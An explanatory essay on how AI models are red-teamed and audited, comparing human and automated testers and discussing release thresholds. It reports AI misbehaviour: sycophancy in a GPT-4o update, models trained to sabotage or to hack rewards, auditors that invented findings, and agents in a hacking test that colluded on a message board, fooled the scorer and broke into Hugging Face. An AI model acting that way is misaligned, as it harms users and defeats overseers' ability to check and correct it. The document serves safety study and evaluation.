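Each audit starts with a *seed*, a short instruction in plain language. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, one model, the *auditor*, has to play a user near the start of a manic episode and find out whether the model under test, the *target*, will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and sends a first message about emptying a savings account that night and driving to Nevada. If the scenario needs tools, such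 as a database, the auditor makes up the tools and their results. The target sees only this staged material.

After each reply, the auditor decides what to send next. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The auditor remembers the abandoned branch but the target does not, so the auditor can check whether the target repeats a sensible refusal when the request is reworded. The conversation ends when the auditor stops it or it reaches the turn limit (30 by default).

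A third model, the *judge*, then reads all the branches and scores the target from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy, citing the messages behind each score. In the manic-episode example, the target gets a 6 for sycophancy because it helped plan the trip after the auditor softened the request. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions, and a full run takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. People then read the results, change or add seeds, and run the audit again.

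A person makes choices at every stage:

| Stage | What the models do | What a person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Nothing yet | Which behaviours to look for, and in what situations |
| Scenario | The auditor invents the user, setting and tools | Which model is the auditor, and how strictly to filter out unrealistic steps |
| Conversation | The auditor and target exchange messages | The maximum length and the number of repeats |
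| Scoring | The judge scores and summarises the transcript | The judge, the dimensions and how to combine repeats |
| Interpretation | The judge cites its evidence | Whether the audit worked, and what the scores mean |
| Next round | Nothing until the new seeds are ready | What to change, and when to stop |

Some of these seemingly technical choices can change the verdict. Petri averages the scores from repeated runs of a seed by default, but Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists other options, including taking the highest score. Suppose a target scores 1 for dangerous behaviour in four runs and 9 in the fifth. The average is 2.6, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 9. The maximum is better for finding rare failures, but a single mistake by the judge can raise it.

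The audit itself can also go wrong, so the judge scores whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, whether the scenario was realistic and whether the target recognised the test. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to look at these scores first and, if any are poor, to read the transcript themselves. This is sensible, but it means that the judge's own scores determine which audits a person checks. A developer should also read some transcripts from audits that the judge scored well.

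### Human and automated teams compared

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports the widest gap between people and machines. GPT-Red is a model trained to attack other models, and its training automates the step that Petri leaves to people between rounds. It earns a reward when an attack works, and the defending models earn one for resisting and finishing their task, so each side improves against the other. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a fixed set of scenarios where the attacker plants text to make GPT-5.1 act against its user's wishes. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and people in 13 per cent.

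OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts on each side, which can greatly affect the comparison. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such comparisons are hard to make fair. Automated systems often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do. Human entrants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average success rate can understate how well a professional team would do.

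*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows the effect of extra attempts. The researchers analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 challenges on a platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Most challenges involved getting a language model to reveal something it was supposed to protect. People who used automation at any point on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for people who worked only by hand.

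Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Across all the challenges, 1.97 per cent of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and all had that chance of success, a session of 8 would have a 15 per cent chance of at least one success, and a session of 472 would almost always have one. On the hardest challenge, where only 0.03 per cent of attempts succeeded, the chance would be 0.2 per cent with 8 attempts and 13 per cent with 472. The number of attempts alone could therefore explain the advantage of automation. Mulla and colleagues also used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated, so their comparison is partly between persistent users and those who gave up.

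The study also doesn't show what AI can do without people. Users chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled to begin with. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise a strategy and software then try variations on it. This is plausible, but in their data purely automated approaches succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and mixed ones 63.1 per cent. People may have switched methods because a challenge was hard, so these figures don't show which approach is better.

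Automation has a clearer advantage in cost. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, generates successful attacks for an average of no more than $0.10 each. Its first 500 successes, which would cost at most $50, covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies. A human expert could hardly write one attack per category for that price. However, the experiment measured coverage against the system's own list of risks, so it can't reveal a risk that the list omits. Automated systems can also require expensive training before they are cheap to run. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs.

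Lack of variety is also less of a weakness in automated red-teaming than it once was. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an automated attacker trained against the agent in the Atlas browser found strategies that had appeared in neither the company's human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports. Some of its attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Anthropic's automated system met the company's goal of doing at least as well as the people in its bug bounty. Neither result shows how many attacks only the people found, which a developer would need to know before it stopped using human red-teamers.

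In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a study of ordinary computer security, professionals found several weaknesses that an AI agent called ARTEMIS had missed. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four of them, it found each one at least once. It had the technical skill but hadn't recognised what to look for. It also tended to move on from a machine after finding some other, often minor, problem. Newer agents may miss less, but a success rate would not reveal this kind of failure, because ARTEMIS had still found a problem.

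People and machines can add to each other's work. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an attacker that succeeded 75 per cent of the time with strategies from people and 78 per cent with strategies from an AI. With both, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time according to the paper's table, or 86 per cent according to its text. The gain is modest, and it came from human ideas that software carried out.

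### Audits with a known answer

A success rate measures how often a search finds something, but safety reviewers also need to know what the search missed. Anthropic ran into this problem when it audited Claude Opus 4. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that audits took a great deal of researchers' time and that it was hard to tell whether an audit had caught everything.

Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw in a model and then auditing it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four human teams investigated a model that exploited biases in its reward system and hid that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model so that others could test their auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

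In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's pre-release audit the same kind of test. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

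Bowman identified all five models correctly, which would happen once in 32 tries by tossing a coin for each. The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three models that sabotaged. Its scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left it out and the averages hid it. If 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

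The audit that Treutlein and colleagues ran did require a person, as they conclude, but software could probably take over what that person did. A second AI reviewer, which the experiment didn't include, could investigate the highest-scoring transcripts one at a time. The automated auditor would also have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the saboteurs' scores would have stood out.

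The experiment was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, and Bowman knew the set might contain some. In a routine audit, a reviewer who expects to find nothing may miss more, as people do when they search X-ray images for rare targets. Bowman also missed some evidence, including one saboteur's outright statement of its goal.

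*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. The researchers trained a large Claude model, named Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that contained known loopholes. The model learned to cheat for reward, and the habit spread to other settings. In simulated cyber tests, some of which imitated recent real incidents, it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version from before this training never made such attacks.

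Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that the model Hacker-Opus was misaligned. It appeared aligned in tests that lacked a clear grader or a way to gain reward by misbehaving. Running the same tests more times would not have helped much, because they did not include the situation that set off the bad behaviour. The simulations that did expose it depended on somebody knowing which situation to build.

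AI auditors are improving, but their training can go wrong in the same way as the training of the models they test. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for drawing out worrying behaviour or for identifying a behaviour planted in the target. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. A developer using such an auditor would see its success rate rise while its findings became unreliable.

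Rosu and Wang solved most of this by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and by using targets with nothing planted for half of the training. Their auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never raised false alarms. But they also cite AuditBench, a 2026 study in which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against targets hardened to resist them. So far, auditors do well only against models that don't hide their flaws, and a safety review should worry most about the models that do.

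### Which parts can run without people

Searching for attacks is the part of red-teaming that comes closest to being fully automatable. Once somebody has defined a harm and software can confirm when an attack succeeds, human attackers add little except variety. But one automated attacker isn't enough. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. This shows that the model resists GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence about other attackers, because the model was trained against GPT-Red. A review needs at least one search, by people or a different AI system, that played no part in training.

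Making scenarios realistic is harder to automate, partly because Petri's auditor normally invents the whole setting. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that it invents a different one each time, so two runs of the same seed are hard to compare. Petri has an optional filter in which a model rates how realistic the auditor's steps are, but by default that model is the auditor itself. Training raised the realism score of Rosu and Wang's auditor from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, but they acknowledge that current auditors often produce unrealistic investigations.

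Developers can avoid much of this invention by copying the real setting. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target model inside the software, instructions and tools it would have in actual use. This gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested, and once somebody has chosen which setting to copy, nobody has to invent one. It works less well for uses that don't exist yet, because there is nothing to copy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the seed library, and a developer has to keep extending such a library as people find new uses for models.

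Who should score the outputs depends on the type of harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated scoring throughout, although the researchers would have preferred people. But for the unfamiliar harms in their tests, human graders would have needed specialist knowledge to tell whether an output was actually harmful. Scoring errors also do more damage here than in an ordinary test, because an attacker that learns from a faulty judge will learn to produce outputs that fool it, and these can fill the results.

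Even an accurate score may not show why a model failed. Google DeepMind's automated audits put Gemini models in 17 scenarios that tempted them to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. *Gram* (2026) attributes many of these cases to overeagerness, including excessive role-play. An overeager agent can do as much damage as a hostile one, but the developer would need a different remedy and might draw a different conclusion about how the model behaves elsewhere. An AI reviewer can help distinguish these explanations by changing one feature of the scenario at a time, but someone must still decide which explanation would be reassuring enough to justify releasing the model.

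The judgement that enough has been tested is the hardest part to hand over, because a search that finds nothing new may have run out of flaws or of ideas. A separate human search can help to distinguish the two. Suppose people find 20 kinds of failure, an automated system finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The automated system has found half of what the people found. If it has also found half of everything, there are about 100 kinds in total:

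N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 50) / 10 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found and m is the number they share. The two lists together contain 60 kinds, so about 40 remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the easy failures, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. This is especially likely when similar AI models run both searches, which is a reason to keep a human search even when it finds far less than the automated one. The people have to work without seeing the AI's findings, or the overlap can't be used for the estimate. The method also can't count failures that neither search could reach, such as those of Hacker-Opus in a set of tests with no clear grader.

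Developers acknowledge that automated audits are incomplete. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Using several methods is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether the combination leaves a gap.

The developer has an interest in deciding that they don't. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to review the scope and quality of its alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Outside reviewers could also hold a developer to a stopping rule that it wrote before the tests began. The rule might require two independent searches, set a minimum overlap between their findings,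 and list the situations that at least one of them must cover. Software could check whether the developer had met the rule, but people would have to decide whether the list was good enough.

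## Noticing a failure nobody thought to test for

A list of tests can cover only failures that somebody has already imagined. A *novel failure* is one that no existing test or rubric in the review names. It differs from a rare instance of a known failure, such as a model granting one of 10,000 requests for help with a weapon. A developer can find a rare instance by running more tests or improving the grader, but more tests won't make a novel failure appear in the scores, even if it occurs throughout the transcripts.

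A failure can be new to a review even if researchers have written about it for years, because developers may not have tested for it yet. Catching one takes three skills: *anticipating* the failure early enough to write a test, *noticing* odd behaviour in a transcript or conversation, and *recognising* that the behaviour is serious enough to act on. In two well-documented cases at OpenAI, staff noticed something odd, but the company carried on.

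### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

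The automated tests had generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers had also spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls "vibe checks". They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

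OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. But no deployment test measured sycophancy, so the failure was still new to the review.

OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

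Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that OpenAI had trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. But people at OpenAI made that decision, and the A/B results came from human users. User approval was a particularly poor check on this update because OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test partly measured the same ratings. The test was therefore likely to reward the fault that the training had helped to produce.

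The case shows that experts can notice what tests miss, but not how often they do. OpenAI does not say how many harmless updates had also felt slightly off to somebody. Suppose 1 update in 20 is harmful, and testers report unease about 80 per cent of the harmful updates and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. Blocking every update that made a tester uneasy would then stop about seven harmless updates for each harmful one. Investigating the unease would be much less disruptive. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and written a quick test before launching the update.

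After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned, for some updates, an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception or personality, for example, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. That commitment could help with the next unexpected failure, while the sycophancy tests help only with one that is already known.

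### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had intended each agent to work in isolation, but in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

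Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, asked whether existing alignment tests could have predicted the incident. They broke it into four behaviours: agents wrote to shared infrastructure inappropriately, asked other agents for help, shared what they had discovered, and used those discoveries to reach outside systems. They say that standard tests don't measure most of these behaviours, and that safety researchers had not flagged them as especially concerning.

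They offer no survey of the field to support that judgement, and researchers had known for years that models cheat on tests, though the combination was less familiar. Alignment tests usually check for one behaviour in one run, whereas here several behaviours, some of them minor, compounded over thousands of runs. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 known behaviours can form 116,280 sequences of four different behaviours.

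Slocum and colleagues first recreated each behaviour by hand, in simplified environments with publicly available models. The work was slow, and they say it succeeded only because they knew what they were looking for. In one task, the model GLM 5.2 lacked access to the data it needed. It expressed concern about making up data in 47 of 64 runs, but reservations about hacking in only 2. Models often guessed that the task was a test of whether they would fabricate an answer. A model can therefore look careful about the failure it expects a test to measure while ignoring another.

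The researchers then automated the process with a system based on Petri, the auditing tool described earlier. The auditor received little more than a general description of each behaviour and invented its own scenarios. It elicited all four behaviours, but requests for help from other agents took far more attempts than the rest. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of at least one success is

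N = ln(0.2) / ln(1 − p).

This is about 16 attempts when p is 10 per cent, 160 when it is 1 per cent and 1,600 when it is 0.1 per cent. Slocum and colleagues had another agent review each round of attempts and suggest new ideas, which reduced the computing power needed for the hardest behaviour by a factor of 2.2.

Machines can therefore find such a failure once somebody has described it, but here the descriptions came from the incident. Slocum and colleagues did not try to have AI anticipate failures, so their study is evidence that experts are poor at anticipating them, but not that AI would do better. An AI could easily write 10,000 descriptions of possible failures. Testing each one 160 times would take 1.6 million audits, and somebody would still have to decide which of the resulting behaviours mattered.

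OpenAI also had chances to catch the problem as it developed. The dates in the table come from the company's technical report on the incident and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | How | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there was forbidden internet access | An internal team saw it | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance |
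| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board | Automated alert | On-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Automated alert after an outage | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Somebody had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
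| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | Automated alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

Staff or automated alerts had picked up related behaviour three times before the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that on 27 June responders worked out that the agents were using a message board. The main failures were in recognising what this meant and telling the people who could stop the tests.

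Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Previously, somebody had to recognise a danger in order to stop a run. The new rule suits novel failures because responders must pause even when nobody can yet explain what is wrong.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring system, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company was not running such monitors on these tests at the time. It had also used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well they would have caught it as a novel failure.

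### Who decides that a case is new

One common proposal is to automate routine reviews and send novel cases to people. Meta has tried this with its reviews of privacy and other risks in new product features, which raise the same problem of separating routine cases from novel ones as reviews of AI models do. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements. They would then confirm that they had met the requirements.

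Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But internal documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Product teams would decide whether to request a human review for projects with new risks. Meta judges these teams on how quickly they launch products, and Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy.

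Each possible sorter has a weakness. The product team knows the feature best but gains from calling it routine. An AI system can compare the feature with past cases, but if the questionnaire doesn't cover whatever is new, the case will look ordinary. An independent person can ask further questions but has to look at every case. This would take less time than it sounds. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Five minutes on each of 30,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. Five minutes may be too short to find a subtle risk, but someone outside the product team would have looked at each case.

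Meta says it audits automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. Such audits need to be large. If auditors found no problem in a random sample of 300 from 27,000 automated cases, as many as 270 of the 27,000 could still have needed human review.

Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported that Meta cut roles in its risk organisation in October 2025 because technology could handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that the cuts affected more than 100 people. In March 2026, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, Protti (2026), wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI now does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact problems. Protti gives no figures for how many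 novel cases the first pass misses. With fewer experts, managers may also be tempted to call fewer cases novel.

Meta has published better evidence on automated code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes RADAR, which uses a risk score, fixed checks and an AI reviewer to approve low-risk changes. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. The comparison overstates RADAR's benefit, because a system that selects the safest changes should see fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. Sorting by risk is also easier for code, where incidents and reversals provide regular feedback, than for decisions about privacy or a new AI model, where feedback is rarely as clear.

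Average accuracy can hide poor performance on unusual cases. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta found its newer AI systems for moderating posts make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people. Employees complained that the AI often fails to understand nuance, particularly outside English. Meta and the employees could both be right. Suppose people get 10 per cent of both ordinary and unusual cases wrong, while AI gets 8 per cent of ordinary cases and 22 per cent of unusual ones wrong. If 1 case in 20 is unusual, the AI makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people overall but more than twice as many on unusual cases.

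Reviewers can make the same sorting mistake when they decide how closely to examine a new version of a model. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be "fairly subtle", but later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

### Whether people should do the noticing

The argument for leaving this work to humans rests on four claims: serious failures will occur that no test covers, people are better than AI at noticing them and seeing why they matter, people can examine enough of the material to find them, and no other method would catch them equally well. The two OpenAI cases establish the first claim, but the other three need more scrutiny.

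Some evidence suggests that people judge unfamiliar behaviour better than AI systems do. Wijk and colleagues used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that nobody caught for some time, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. They also tended to uncritically adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The automated auditor in Anthropic's sabotage exercise had a similar weakness.

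However, people were poor at recognising the failure in both OpenAI cases. The evidence favours skilled people who have time to investigate and no stake in a launch, and most reviewers don't work under those conditions.

Time is the weakest part of the argument. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens, the units of text that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, reading them all would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than 32 working years. Three people working ten hours a day for the six days of the investigation could have read fewer than four transcripts. The investigators instead used about $400,000 of AI credits, or roughly $6 for each of those 65,000 hours, and said that a similar investigation would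 have been completely infeasible without AI.

Sampling reduces the work, but less so when the failure is rare. The next table shows how many randomly chosen transcripts a person must read for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example.

| Share of transcripts with the failure | Transcripts to read | Hours at 10 minutes each | Hours at 50 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 10 | 2,950 |
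| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 500 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 50,000 | 15 million |

The figures assume that readers recognise the failure on sight. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about twice as many transcripts. Human reading is practical for common failures in short conversations, probably including GPT-4o's sycophancy, but much less practical for long agent runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests. If it launched 50,000, a random sample of about 125 transcripts would probably have included at least one from the 1,200 agents that used the message board, but reading the sample could have taken 6,000 hours.

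AI can do much of this reading if the developer asks it open questions as well as giving it a rubric. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a model that scored unexpectedly low on a hacking test. People read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the model had refused certain steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". A keyword search could have missed some refusals because the wording varied. The guide suggests asking an AI where an agent departed from a known solution, or what changed across many runs after a certain date. But in the hacking test, the researchers knew where to look because the score was low, and a novel failure may leave the scores normal.

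Another method is to let the AI propose a new category when nothing on its list fits. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), an AI analyst matched descriptions of agents' behaviour to a list of categories or proposed a new one, and the six co-authors decided whether to accept each proposal. They later ran the analyst on fresh descriptions to see whether any new categories emerged. A safety grader could have the same option. If it proposes nothing new, though, it may be forcing strange behaviour into familiar categories. A developer can check for this by planting a behaviour that isn't on the list.

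People also must be able to check what an AI reader reports. *Transect* (2026) warns that using language models to analyse transcripts gives researchers many choices that can affect the result. The tool it presents links each finding to its source in the transcript. A reviewer can then confirm that the AI described an event correctly, but the links don't reveal an important event the AI left out.

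Anomaly detection software flags unusual activity, so nobody has to name the failure in advance. It produced the alert that led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym tests. It works less well when each output looks ordinary, as a single flattering reply does. It can also miss behaviour that has become normal. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, unauthorised communication between agents became more common over time. Software that used recent runs as its baseline could have stopped flagging it, so a developer should also compare a new model with earlier ones.

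Reports from users and other outsiders catch some of the remaining failures. They helped OpenAI identify the sycophancy problem within two days of the full rollout, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But these reports come only after people have been exposed to the failure, and only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the model. They are therefore a poor safeguard against an irreversible catastrophe, though a reasonable one against an annoying personality. A small trial with volunteers exposes fewer people but may miss rare failures.

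AI readers and anomaly detectors should do most of the noticing, because they can search far more material than people can. People should read a small random sample of raw transcripts to find common failures that the software overlooks. There is a stronger case for having people judge which findings matter, because AI reviewers still often miss the significance of what they find, and because deciding that a new kind of harm counts takes authority as well as skill. The people responsible need to see unexplained findings directly, not only an AI's summary, and must be able to pause a release before anyone has proved that the behaviour is dangerous.

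The part of that claim about performance could weaken, and a developer can test whether it has. The developer could give people and an AI reviewer the same transcripts from before a past incident, without saying what went wrong, and see which of them ranks the warning signs among their most important findings. People who have read about the incident and models trained on accounts of it can't be used as reviewers, so each test needs a new failure, either planted or not yet public.

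## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A release decision depends on how likely the model is to cause serious harm and how high a likelihood is acceptable in return for its benefits. Testing helps to establish how likely harm is. But two people who agree on that can still disagree about whether to release the model, and more testing won't resolve that disagreement.

### A threshold for release

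Suppose a safe release brings a benefit B, a harmful one causes a loss L, and holding the model back brings neither. If the probability of harm is p, releasing the model is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is better than holding it back when

p < B / (B + L).

If the benefit, B, is 1 and the loss, L, is 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1 per cent. If L is 9,999, the threshold is 0.01 per cent. An estimate of 0.5 per cent is therefore low enough for release if someone thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, but too high if they think it would be 9,999 times as large. The estimate would have to fall by a factor of 50 before people with these two views both supported release.

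The formula does not specify whose benefits and losses count. Suppose B is 1 and L is 99, and a company keeps half of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the loss. If it counts only its own share, B is 0.5 and L is 9.9, and its threshold rises from 1 to 4.8 per cent. It would then release a model with a 2 per cent chance of serious harm, although the expected loss to everyone exceeds the expected benefit. Risk also accumulates over multiple releases. A company that releases 20 models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of serious harm, has an 18 per cent chance of causing it at least once.

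Some people think no benefit can justify an irreversible catastrophe, or harm to people who never agreed to the risk. This is also a value judgement, and the formula can't show that it is mistaken.

Companies sometimes use "threshold" for the size of a harm instead of its probability. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* applies the word to the framework's cutoff of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That cutoff determines which harms count, but not what probability of them is acceptable. OpenAI notes that its other policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently. The April 2025 version of that policy set the cutoff at death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 100 people would count under the first policy but fall far below the cutoff in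 the second.

### Whether graders can leave values out

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the people who supply evidence can avoid judging how much risk is tolerable. They call this the problem of *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that if accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's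 job, so is making value judgements.

Whoever designs a pass-or-fail grader chooses, perhaps without noticing, how much worse it is to miss a dangerous output than to flag a harmless one. If a miss is M times as bad, the grader should flag any output whose probability of being dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + M). When M is 999, that threshold is 0.1 per cent. Flagging only outputs that are more likely to be dangerous than not amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

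Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis matters to people with different needs. The evidence that a vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for a vet but not for a doctor who vaccinates children.

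A developer can follow Jeffrey's advice by having its grader report the probability that an output is dangerous, for example 3 per cent. It could use the same scores with a strict cut-off before a public release and a looser one before a trial with 200 vetted employees. This works only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that about 3 in every 100 outputs scored at 3 per cent are dangerous. Language models' stated confidence may not be reliable enough. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's confidence was only a moderate guide to whether its answer was right.

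Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 3 per cent confident doesn't require accepting any further hypothesis. That seems right about belief, but the testing in a safety review also has to stop at some point. An estimate of 3 per cent might rest on 100 tests or on 10,000, and whether 100 are enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

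Heather Douglas raised a more serious difficulty for Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Values can enter before anyone calculates a probability, through the choice of methods and the way researchers classify their data. One of her cases was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists examined slides of rat livers for tumours, and others who later re-examined the slides classified some of them differently. Calling borderline slides malignant makes a chemical look more dangerous, so a probability calculated from the slides depends on how the pathologists classified the borderline ones.

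A rubric for an automated grader has the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle to finishing a task. Suppose a model plainly lies about obstacles in 20 of 1,000 transcripts and omits a known obstacle from its report in another 60.

| Rubric | Transcripts counted as deceptive | Rate | Verdict if the limit is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
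| Counts only plain lies | 20 | 2% | Release |
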